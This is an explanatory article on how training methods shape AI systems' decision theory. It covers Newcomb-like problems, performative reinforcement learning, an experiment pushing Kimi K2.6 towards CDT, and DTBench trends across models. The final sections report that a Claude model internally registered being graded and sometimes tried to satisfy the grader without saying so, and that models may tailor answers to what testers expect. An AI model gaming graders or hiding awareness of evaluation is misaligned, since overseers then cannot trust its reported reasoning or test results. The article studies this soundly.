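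Fusco proposes dropping the requirement that deliberation move in small improvements. Many of these rules come from the study of evolution, where the probabilities stand for the shares of a population that behave in different ways. Unlike a person, a population can't plan ahead. Fusco would allow the resident to set off for Secaucus although it looks worse at first, because by the time she gets there she will be confident that she chose well. Her starting point then no longer determines her choice, but staying in Hoboken for $10 is still permissible too.

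One could instead look for a theory whose advice doesn't change as the agent makes up its mind. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible theory of that kind satisfies the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which roughly says that if one option is better than another whether or not some event happens, it is better overall. Gallow thinks those who want stability must give up the principle.

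### What the agent earns by deliberating

A causal agent has a reason to stop deliberating at equilibrium, because further thought wouldn't change its beliefs, but it may still do poorly there. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, suppose the agent starts out thinking that the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that it is equally likely to make either choice. It expects to win $500,500. Taking both boxes always looks better than its current average across the two choices, so each step of deliberation makes it more confident that it will take both and less confident that the million is there. By the end of deliberation, it expects to win $11,000.

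Arntzenius's requirement to be in the best equilibrium can't help her, because this problem has only one. He doesn't regard the lost money as a fault, since he dismisses the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. But stable deliberation again favours two-boxing for the same causal reasons, so it isn't a test that both sides could accept.

In the adversarial offer, a causalist never comes to prefer declining, however long she deliberates, because at least one box always seems worth more than its price. If she treats the two boxes alike, she ends up evenly undecided about which to buy, and she still loses 25 cents on average if the seller correctly predicts three purchases in four.

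In Death in Damascus, the equilibrium is to go to Aleppo with probability two thirds. This is the best policy if Death knows only the man's probabilities. But if Death also foresees where the man will actually go, that policy earns 3.33 on average, while always going to Aleppo earns 5. Joyce and Armendt would let the man break the tie either way. But if Death can read the tie-breaking rule in a machine's code, a rule that favours Aleppo earns 5 and one that favours Damascus earns 0.

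The designer of a deliberating agent must therefore choose its initial beliefs about itself, its update rule and its way of breaking ties, and each choice can change what the agent earns. Requiring equilibrium doesn't settle these choices, so the designer needs another standard. If that standard is average winnings, the designer could apply it directly to whole policies, and would then sometimes choose a policy that the agent's deliberation would reject.

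## What reward selects when the environment responds to the policy

Designers usually train an AI system, often by reinforcement learning, instead of writing its decision procedure by hand. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an act and receives a number called a reward. It gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. Value-based methods estimate how much reward follows each act and favour the acts with the highest estimates. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of the acts in the direction that seems to raise the average reward. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the act.

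A designer could try to settle the dispute between decision theories by training an agent on Newcomb's problem, with its winnings as reward, and seeing whether it learns to take one box. The result depends on what the predictor responds to and on what the training method averages.

### Newcomblike decision processes

In the standard model, the next state and the reward depend only on the state and the act, so it cannot represent a predictor that reads the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues therefore study Newcomblike decision processes, in which both may also depend on the policy.

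Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose makers have it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day, and the trial may well favour careful driving. But once many of these cars are on the road and people know they rarely take risks, drivers may cut them off. Journeys then take longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. People have already treated cautious self-driving cars this way. Bell and colleagues think most real settings are only partly like this, because most of a car's surroundings respond to what it does, not to its policy.

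In this version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the open box holds 5. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the closed box, but not which act the agent will end up choosing. It puts 10 in the closed box with probability p.

| Act | Closed box full (probability p) | Closed box empty (probability 1 − p) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
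| Take both | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

This is highest when p = 1, so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10.

A value-based learner doesn't compare policies. It keeps one estimate for each act, and after each round it moves the estimate for the act it took towards the reward it received:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

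where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the estimates keep up with the policy, the learner sees the payoffs in the following table.

| Probability of one-boxing | Payoff of one-boxing | Payoff of two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing yields 5 more in every row, so the learner takes both boxes more and more often. As it does, the predictor becomes less likely to fill the closed box, which lowers the reward for both acts. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5, half of what the best policy gets.

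### What the usual gradient leaves out

Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to later work, but the same problem arises there. Write R₁(p) and R₂(p) for the average payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing, and J(p) for the average payoff of the policy:

J(p) = p × R₁(p) + (1 − p) × R₂(p)

By the product rule, a small increase in p changes the average at the rate

dJ/dp = [R₁(p) − R₂(p)] + [p × R₁′(p) + (1 − p) × R₂′(p)]

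The first bracket is the effect of taking one box more often while the payoffs stay the same. The second is the effect of the predictor's response, which changes the payoffs. In the example, the first bracket is 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. Both payoffs rise by 10 for each unit increase in p, so the second bracket is 10. The full gradient is therefore 5, which points towards one-boxing, although the first bracket alone points towards two-boxing.

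The usual estimator captures only the first bracket. Policy-gradient methods control the probabilities through an adjustable parameter, here θ, with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ)). After each round, the learner multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen act's probability changes with θ, and moves θ by an amount proportional to the result. That rate is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing, so the average update is proportional to

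p × (1 − p) × R₁(p) + (1 − p) × (−p) × R₂(p) = p(1 − p) × [R₁(p) − R₂(p)] = −5p(1 − p)

The true gradient with respect to θ is +5p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the estimator gives −1.25, but the correct value is +1.25. The magnitudes match only because the small sum is half the large one. With the original $1,000 and $1,000,000, the first bracket is −1,000 and the full gradient with respect to p is 999,000.

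This follows from how the policy gradient is derived. According to the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment strongly affects what the agent experiences, but its rules don't contain the policy's parameters, so they drop out when one differentiates. The agent can therefore improve its policy without knowing how the environment works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to the same step in the proof, which requires that the reward and transition terms not depend on the policy's parameters, θ. When a predictor reads the policy, those terms do depend on θ.

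*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for environments that respond to the policy. Its formula adds two terms to the usual one, the first for how rewards change with the policy and the second for how transitions between states change with it. In a problem with a single state, such as this one, the transition term vanishes and the reward term equals the second bracket above. To use the formula, the learner needs a model of how its environment responds.

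A learner can also estimate the gradient by trying slightly different policies and comparing their total earnings. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) build an algorithm on this idea and prove that it finds the best policy if the environment responds smoothly and a term that rewards randomness in the policy is strong enough. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that runs p = 0.6 for a while and then p = 0.4 will average 8 and then 7. Dividing the difference of 1 by the change of 0.2 in p gives the correct gradient of 5.

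### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) takes its framework from research on predictions that change what they predict. Basu and colleagues build on it, as do Chen and Huang. A policy is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other policy in the environment that it brings about. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment that it brings about. In the Newcomb example, always taking both boxes is stable and always taking one is optimal.

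Their own example also has one state. If an agent takes act a with probability θ, a pays ½ − εθ and b pays ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Always taking b is stable and earns ½ per step. Taking a with probability ¼ earns ½ + ε/8, because occasionally taking a raises the payoff of b. But this policy isn't stable, since b pays more than a while the agent follows the policy.

Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which the designer releases a policy, waits for the environment to respond, then finds and releases the best policy for the new environment. They prove that this process approaches a stable policy if the environment doesn't respond too strongly and the objective includes a large enough smoothing penalty. The same is true, under similar conditions, if the designer takes only a small step towards a better policy each time. Neither process is designed to find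 the optimal policy, and in Newcomb's problem retraining would lead to two-boxing after one round.

The difference can be large. Basu and colleagues compared their method with two retraining methods in a small simulated grid world, over 1,000 rounds of training and 20 runs. Their method raised the average return from around 0 to about 18. One of the retraining methods became almost perfectly stable, but its average return stayed near 0.

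### Where a learner can settle

The Newcomb result follows from a general theorem. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all best given that the agent follows it. The theorem requires that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes acts that it estimates to be best or nearly best. It also requires that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges.

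An environment is continuous if small changes in the policy produce small changes in how the environment behaves. In such an environment, three widely used ways of updating the estimates, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, meet the second condition if the learner keeps a table of estimates, never completely stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates. The theorem also covers neural networks whose estimates converge to the right values.

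The theorem holds because, if the policy settled on an act that was worse than an alternative, the learner would eventually detect the difference and switch. This proof assumes that the learner keeps trying the alternative. If it explores only finitely many times, the theorem guarantees only that the acts it continues to take are equally good. A learner that stopped exploring early could therefore keep taking one box forever, because it would never detect that two-boxing yields 15.

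A ratifiable policy always exists in a continuous environment, and Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic. Even a predictor that has the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code many times, and its forecasts then change smoothly with the policy.

A discontinuous environment may have no ratifiable policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) considers learners that choose one of several policies at random at the start of each episode, with the environment responding to the chosen policy. A simple algorithm that shifts probability towards acts that have done well then approaches a weaker kind of stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. A single policy meets this weaker condition when the usual gradient offers no further improvement. In problems with several states, the condition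 can hold even though another policy would do clearly better in the same environments. It doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where a mixture of policies falls short of stability by 5 times its average probability of one-boxing, so only two-boxing meets the condition.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. A common exploration method, ε-greedy, takes the act with the highest estimated value except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it tries something else. An ε-greedy learner's policy can't converge in the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, because only an even mixture of the two cities is ratifiable and the learner always strongly favours one.

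Another common method, softmax, can mix acts in any proportion. It makes the probability of each act proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the act's estimated value and T is the temperature. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost evenly among the acts, and at a low one it almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. Designers usually lower the temperature during training.

Bell and colleagues constructed a game, the Repellor Problem, in which even softmax fails. It has three acts arranged in a circle, and the reward for each act rises with the agent's probability of taking the next one. When the policy is close to an even mixture, each act also earns a bonus that grows with its own probability. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy. But if one act becomes slightly more common than the others, its bonus rises, so the learner takes it still more often and moves away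 from the mixture. They prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges in this game if it keeps exploring and uses the same learning rate for every act.

Even if a learner's policy keeps changing, the proportions in which it has taken each act may settle. For learners whose policy at any given time nearly always picks one particular act, Bell and colleagues prove that if the proportions settle, every act with a lasting share must give the same reward when the agent always takes it. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, where Death is less harmful in Aleppo, always going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and always going to Damascus gives 0, so the two cities can't both keep a lasting share. Another condition they prove rules out going to Damascus nearly all the time, as long as exploration isn't skewed. So if an ε-greedy learner's proportions settle, it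 goes to Aleppo nearly always and gets about 5, although the ratifiable policy gets 6.67.

In Newcomb's problem, failing to settle can help. Suppose that an ε-greedy learner averages all its past payoffs, explores less and less without ever stopping, and has so far nearly always taken one box:

1. Its estimate for one-boxing is about 10. Each time it tries two-boxing as an experiment, it gets 15, so the estimate for two-boxing rises above 10.
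2. It switches to two-boxing. The predictor sees the new policy and empties the closed box, and the learner gets 5.
3. One payoff of 5 cancels one payoff of 15, so the estimate for two-boxing soon falls below 10. The estimate for one-boxing has hardly changed, because the learner has hardly tried it since the switch.
4. It goes back to one-boxing, and the cycle starts again.

The learner takes both boxes only about twice as often as it experiments with doing so, and it experiments less and less. It therefore takes one box almost all the time, and its reward averages close to 10. This doesn't contradict the theorem about ratifiability, since the policy never converges. But this outcome depends on where the learner starts. If it begins by trying both acts equally often, its estimates are about 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, and it takes both boxes from then on.

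### Cooling and cycling

Bell and colleagues also ran softmax learners on asymmetric Death in Damascus. They chose this version because its ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, is easy to distinguish from the even mixture that any softmax learner follows at high temperatures. They set the temperature at step n to n^(−a) and varied a, which determines how fast the temperature falls. They counted a run as successful if the learner's estimated value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. This threshold separates learners following the ratifiable policy from those that always go to Aleppo.

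Learners that cooled slowly enough converged reliably, and faster cooling made success less likely. The success rate has a visible kink at a = 0.5, which persisted over 510,000 trials for each value of a in that region.

The kink probably has to do with errors in the estimates. To go to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus, a softmax learner must value Aleppo more than Damascus by 0.69 times the temperature. As the temperature falls, this gap shrinks, until a small error in the estimates is enough to send the learner to one city almost every time. The error in an average of n random payoffs shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.5). If a is above 0.5, the temperature falls faster than the error.

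Slow cooling doesn't seem to help in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The learner's opponent chooses each act with the same probability as the learner does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three acts equally often, which earns −3 on average. A learner that always played rock would do better, because its opponent would also always play rock and every game would be a draw. But always playing rock isn't ratifiable, since paper would beat an opponent that always plays rock.

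Bell and colleagues ran five softmax learners whose temperature fell slowly, as 1 ÷ log t, where t is the number of games played. The probability of playing rock kept swinging. In five runs with ε-greedy learners, which explored 1% of the time, even the overall proportions failed to settle. The learners kept to one act for a while, then switched to the act that beats it, and these periods grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner ever settles in this game.

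Learning from the values of acts can work even when an opponent knows the policy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a loss subtracts only as much as a win adds, some value-based methods learn to play each move with equal probability, which is the best policy.

### When reward favours one-boxing

A small change to the predictor reverses the result in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees the act the agent will draw, and fills the closed box only if that act is one-boxing, then one-boxing always yields 10 and two-boxing always yields 5. A policy that one-boxes with probability p still averages 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, so a designer who looked only at each policy's average reward couldn't tell the two problems apart. But value-based and policy-gradient learners now both learn to take one box, because the reward for each act no longer depends on the policy. The second bracket of the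 gradient is therefore zero, and the usual estimator is correct.

Bell and colleagues point out that this version of Newcomb's problem is closer to the one philosophers usually discuss, and that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it. They think their own version is more realistic for AI systems, which can randomise. The way an agent explores can also determine which version it faces. When an ε-greedy learner experiments with two-boxing, it finds a full box if the predictor simulated it without its random experiments, and an empty one if the simulation included them.

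In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) trained simple learners on a Newcomb problem about robots that repair leaking undersea oil wells. Repairing a leak corresponds to one-boxing, and the prediction matches the robot's act with a fixed probability. One learner used SARSA, and the other averaged the past payoffs of each act. After 10,000 rounds, both repaired the leak if the prediction was very accurate and left it alone if the prediction was very inaccurate. They switched at an accuracy of about 75%, where the two acts have the same expected payoff under EDT, and the SARSA learner chose almost at random near that point. The small sum in this problem is half the large one, so payoffs of 10 and 5 give the same threshold.

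In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) gives a general reason for results like these. He considers an agent that faces a series of similar problems and repeats whatever has been followed by high rewards, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. With enough data, comparing the average rewards that followed each act amounts to applying EDT's formula. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial but thinks the result is useful because many people find this description of EDT surprising.

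The same reasoning can favour one-boxing even when the predictor responds to the policy, if the records combine different policies. Suppose the agent took one box with probability 90% in half the recorded rounds and with probability 10% in the other half.

| Source of the records | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% policy | 9 | 14 |
| 10% policy | 1 | 6 |
| All rounds together | 8.2 | 6.8 |

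Two-boxing yields 5 more under each policy, but one-boxing has the higher average overall because most of it happened when the closed box was likely to be full. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A learner that averages all these records will take one box, while a learner that compares the two choices within each policy will take both. The ε-greedy learner that kept returning to one-boxing did so because its estimates also combined payoffs from before and after each switch.

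The "Why ain'cha rich?" dispute therefore reappears as a question about how to group training data. Causalists would object that the combined average attributes to one-boxing money that was due to the 90% policy.

One-boxing also spreads when whole policies compete. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) model a population in which players meet predictors at random and the predictors can observe each player's type. One type accounts for its own predictability when calculating expected utility and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. They show that evolution favours the one-boxers, and that this result requires no unusual assumptions about causation.

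With perfect predictors, one-boxers earn 10 and two-boxers earn 5. If each type reproduces in proportion to its earnings and the population starts out evenly divided, one-boxers make up two thirds of the next generation, four fifths of the one after that and eight ninths of the third. This happens even if no individual learns that one-boxing earns more. But if the predictors couldn't tell the types apart, both types would find the same boxes, and two-boxers would earn 5 more and take over. Selection works similarly when a designer trains many versions of a system and keeps those with the highest total reward. It favors one-boxers only if the predictor responds to each version separately.

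### Planning for the worst case

An agent that considers whole policies in advance doesn't have to learn the value of one-boxing by trial and error. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built simple agents of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). They drew on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Such an agent can keep a set of possible environments without giving each one a probability, and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. When it makes an observation, it keeps track of the value in the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices remain consistent with the plan that looked best in advance.

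In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, p, and expects one-boxing with probability p × (2c − 1) + (1 − c), where c is its accuracy. A policy therefore earns

10 × [p × (2c − 1) + (1 − c)] + (1 − p)

This increases with p if 10 × (2c − 1) > 1, or c > 0.55. The agents took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, and earned the highest possible average. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, including the asymmetric version, and in the coordination game.

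These results provide little evidence about worst-case planning. The researchers gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and only one environment to consider. An ordinary agent with the same information would also take one box if it compared the expected rewards of whole policies. The researchers' agent succeeds because it compares policies and is told how the predictor responds to them.

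Aryal and colleagues tested the worst-case rule separately, in games where the agent chooses between two slot machines. In one game, the first machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change unpredictably every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average payout of at least 0.4. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a prior over the possibilities, and some priors would lead it to play the first machine, though a uniform prior would not.

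In another game, one machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the player sometimes loses 1,000 on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents always took the action that looked best. The table shows how far the typical run fell short of a player who knew everything.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median shortfall |
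|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with accurate beliefs when most worlds were risky, and far better than one that wrongly expected safety. When most worlds were safe, its caution made it lose about 100 times as much as the Bayesian agent. The agents handle only small problems with few outcomes and no sequence of states, and Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended them to larger ones.

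### From training set-up to behaviour

The training method determines which differences in winnings count in favour of an act. The usual policy gradient holds the predictor's response fixed when it compares acts, as CDT does. Averaging the past winnings from each act lets the prediction vary with the act, as EDT does. Competition between whole policies favours the one with the highest expected winnings before the prediction is made. The table applies each method to Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 5.

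| Training set-up | Quantity optimised | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based learning, predictor reads the policy | Payoff of each act under the current policy | Two-boxing if the policy settles, earning 5 |
| Usual policy gradient, predictor reads the policy | Average payoff, ignoring the predictor's response | Two-boxing, earning 5 |
| Full gradient, or comparison of nearby policies | Average payoff, including the predictor's response | One-boxing, earning 10 |
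| Value-based learning or usual policy gradient, predictor foresees the act itself | Payoff of each act, with the prediction following the act | One-boxing if accuracy is above 75% |
| Averages by act over records from different policies | Average payoff among rounds with the same act | One-boxing if one-boxers' boxes were full often enough |
| Competition between types that the predictor can recognise | Average payoff of each type | One-boxing spreads if recognition is above 75% accurate |
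| Infra-Bayesian planning with known payoffs and accuracy | Worst-case average payoff of each policy | One-boxing if accuracy is above 75% |

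## How training shapes the decision theory of language models

The learners in the previous section estimate payoffs or adjust probabilities without endorsing any decision theory. A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the answer scores well, reinforcement learning makes the whole text more likely, including the argument that led to the answer. Training on games could therefore change which decision theory a model endorses as well as how it plays.

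In 2024, Oesterheld and his co-authors conjectured that language models might come to behave broadly as CDT recommends if developers trained them in settings where rewards depend on the policy. In August 2026, researchers tested this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Sixteen answers to one game

The researchers wrote 32 prompts based on the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player was a second instance of the same model reading the same text. In one prompt, two market vendors each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. In another, the model writes down a whole number and cooperates by choosing a prime. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

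Half of the prompts gave the model these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

At each step of training, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by what it would have earned on average against the other 15. They subtracted the group's average grade from each grade and reinforced the answer by the difference, so answers above the average became more likely and those below it less likely.

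Let p be the share of answers that cooperate. In a large group,

cooperator's grade = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

defector's grade = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

group average = p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p

If a share p of answers cooperate, the average grade is p. A cooperator scores 1 − p below the average and a defector scores p above it, so training makes defection more common whatever the current mix. As defection spreads, the average grade falls. When nine in ten answers cooperate, cooperators score 0.8, defectors score 1.8 and the average is 0.9. When every answer defects, they all score 0.

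The arithmetic is similar for a group of 16 answers in which no answer plays against itself. With 12 cooperators, each cooperator scores 0.47, each defector scores 1.6, and the group averages 0.75. Training has no effect when all 16 answers make the same choice, because they all get the same score, which is the average. A model that always cooperated would therefore not change, but a single defection would start the decline in cooperation.

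This game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the agent's policy. So the usual policy gradient is again incomplete, this time because it leaves out the fact that every update also changes the copies.

In the other half of the prompts, a lone defector got 10 instead of 2. If a share p of answers cooperate, the group average is 9p − 8p². This is highest, at about 2.5, when p is 56%, so the group does better with some defection than with none. But defectors still score higher than cooperators at that point, so training continues towards full defection, where the average is 0.

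A different grading rule would have rewarded cooperation. Suppose the researchers had given every answer its group's average grade and reinforced the groups that scored higher than others. With the payoffs in the table, a group with 12 cooperators scores 0.75 and a group with 8 scores 0.5, so cooperative answers would have become more common. This rule follows the full gradient, which includes the effect of the copies' behaviour. Matching each answer with an identical one would also have rewarded cooperation, since two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing.

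### From the game to the theory

Kimi's play settled after 70 steps, and its reasoning also changed. In one answer to the vendors prompt, sampled at the first step, Kimi noted that slashing the price pays more whatever the other vendor does, but reasoned that two identical vendors would choose alike, and held its price. In an answer from step 70, it again considered that the other vendor was a copy, but decided that this didn't matter because neither could influence the other, and slashed its price.

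The change extended to abstract questions. The researchers asked Kimi which decision theory is correct, without offering a list of answers, and collected 1,000 samples. Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training as before. Most of the other answers named FDT or UDT, not EDT.

The researchers also tested Kimi on the 130 questions about attitudes in DTBench, a benchmark of decision-theoretic reasoning. Kimi switched from the answer that only EDT supports to the one that only CDT supports on 24 questions, and switched the other way on 2. The net change equals about 32% of the questions on which it had sided with EDT. The training affected much more than the game it used, since only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 3 were abstract, and the remaining 11 were other kinds of problem with several parties.

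But the effect of training depended heavily on wording. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times out of 20. When the researchers instead asked whether LessWrong, where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, before and after training. In its written reasoning, it argued its way to the forum's view that cooperation is rational. Training seems to have made Kimi more likely to raise the causal argument without giving it a settled view.

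An EDT agent can also defect in this game, so defecting isn't by itself a sign of CDT. An EDT agent cooperates only if its own cooperation raises the probability that the copy cooperates by more than one half, compared with defecting. If it thinks it always makes the same choice but doesn't know which, it can infer the copy's choice from its own and should cooperate. If it already knows that it cooperates in exactly 70% of its answers, it learns nothing about the copy from its choice and should defect. An agent that initially considers every probability of cooperating equally likely should also defect. Its estimate that the copy cooperates would rise to two thirds if it cooperated and fall to one third if it defected, so cooperating is worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3. Answers to abstract questions are therefore better evidence of a shift towards CDT than choices in the game.

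The researchers think their result shows only that such an effect is possible. They simplified the games and chose training details that would make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games that directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general training with several agents could have similar effects, and companies may do far more of it, but the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier. Companies might also easily override it by training for the attitudes they want. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

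One defence they discuss is to teach the model to work out which policy it would selfishly want all its instances to follow, and to follow it. In the basic game such a model always cooperates, so there are no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector gets 4, the best policy is to cooperate only 75% of the time. A model that can't randomise reliably would then drift towards defection, so the researchers suggest giving it a random-number tool. Another option is to tell the model to use CDT during these games, in the hope that the habit won't persist once the instruction is removed. They warn that this could backfire by producing more of the behaviour that training then reinforces.

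### More capable models favour CDT less

Released models show a trend in the opposite direction, and the main evidence for it comes from DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created the benchmark, and Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of its 537 multiple-choice questions. The questions concern situations in which an agent's decision gives evidence about how similar agents behave. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. For example, a question might ask what CDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right, and the authors believe a perfect reasoner would get close to 100%. The other 130 questions have no correct answers because they ask what the model itself favours, such as whether to take one box.

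Oesterheld and his co-authors found that models with higher capability scores tend to favour EDT more. In 2026 DTBench's creators reported that this relationship is almost exact among Anthropic's models, with a correlation of 0.97 between DTBench capability and a preference against CDT's answers (a correlation of 1 would put every point on a straight line). The correlation is 0.95 when capability is measured by TextArena, a more general ranking of models, and the preference's correlation with release date among flagship models is also 0.97. OpenAI's models fit the trend less well, with correlations of 0.55 for DTBench capability, 0.44 for TextArena and 0.45 for release date. Across all models the correlation is 0.8, and it falls only to 0.78 when Anthropic's are excluded.

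Anthropic has reproduced the trend in its own tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, quotes the relevant section of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.7 and calls the trend there nearly perfect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, confirms the finding for newer models. It also reports that capability and agreement with EDT both rise when a model uses more computation on each answer. The benchmark paper tested for this second pattern in the most recent models, but the results were too noisy to be very informative.

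Agreement with EDT on this benchmark may be agreement with FDT, since the two theories give the same answer to most of its questions. thezvi reports that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly. To examine whether FDT could explain the agreement, Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic had no expert judgements about what FDT recommends in these cases, so the counts rely on the model's own reading of the theory.

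FDT explains less of Opus 4.7's disagreement with EDT. Emery Cooper, who co-wrote the benchmark, examined the questions on which that model didn't fully agree with EDT. Some were poor tests of its attitudes. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave as CDT recommends. "No" counts as the CDT answer, though a model could say no for many other reasons. Excluding such questions left 17. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them, so the model was departing from both theories there.

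### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that better reasoners find the case against CDT more convincing. The evidence from extra computation supports this, because differences in training can't explain a change within the same model. Oesterheld and his co-authors also considered whether all models lean equally towards EDT and the weaker ones make more mistakes in applying it. They found that a model's overall capability still predicted its attitude to a scenario after they accounted for how well the model understood it.

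But someone can understand the theories and still accept CDT. After its training, Kimi had moved towards CDT but still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, taking both boxes, as CDT recommends, was the most common answer to Newcomb's problem, chosen by about 39%. A model that thinks for longer also has more chance to recall what others have written about a problem, or to work out which answer the questioner wants.

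What other people have written about decision theory could have a large effect on models trained on it. Much of the online discussion takes place on LessWrong, where one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey of users. Several readers of the benchmark results suggested that Anthropic trains its models on more text from the forum, or on text influenced by it. One added that other companies' models may acquire the same leaning through training on Claude's outputs. This is speculation, but it could explain why models so readily name FDT, a theory that developed largely outside academic philosophy. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named it as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 answers.

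Models may also give the answer they think the questioner expects. In a case of XOR blackmail, where only EDT recommends paying, Mythos 5 recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's work on FDT. It noted that they recommend refusing, concluded that the expected answer was "No", and gave that answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have been influenced by knowing it was being tested. In an informal test by someone else, Fable 5 took both boxes under the ordinary wording, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think for itself. This is hard to reconcile with its unanimous support for FDT unless the wording affects whose opinion it draws on.

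Training could strengthen this habit. Anthropic examined a different version of Mythos 5 with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In some coding exercises, the model often represented internally that it would be graded without mentioning this in its reasoning, and it did so more often as training went on. Usually it seemed only to register the grading, but sometimes it seemed to be trying to satisfy the grader. The translations can contain made-up details, and the exercises weren't about decision theory, so this shows at most that a model can learn to think about what a grader will reward.

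Models may also acquire their attitudes by training with other agents. Whether such training favours EDT or CDT depends on the grading. Giving a team of similar agents a shared reward could favour cooperation, as grading by the group average would have done for Kimi. Kimi instead received competitive training, which discourages cooperation. Anthropic also mentions arguments that reinforcement learning in general may push models towards CDT. If it does, something else must have outweighed that effect in the released models.

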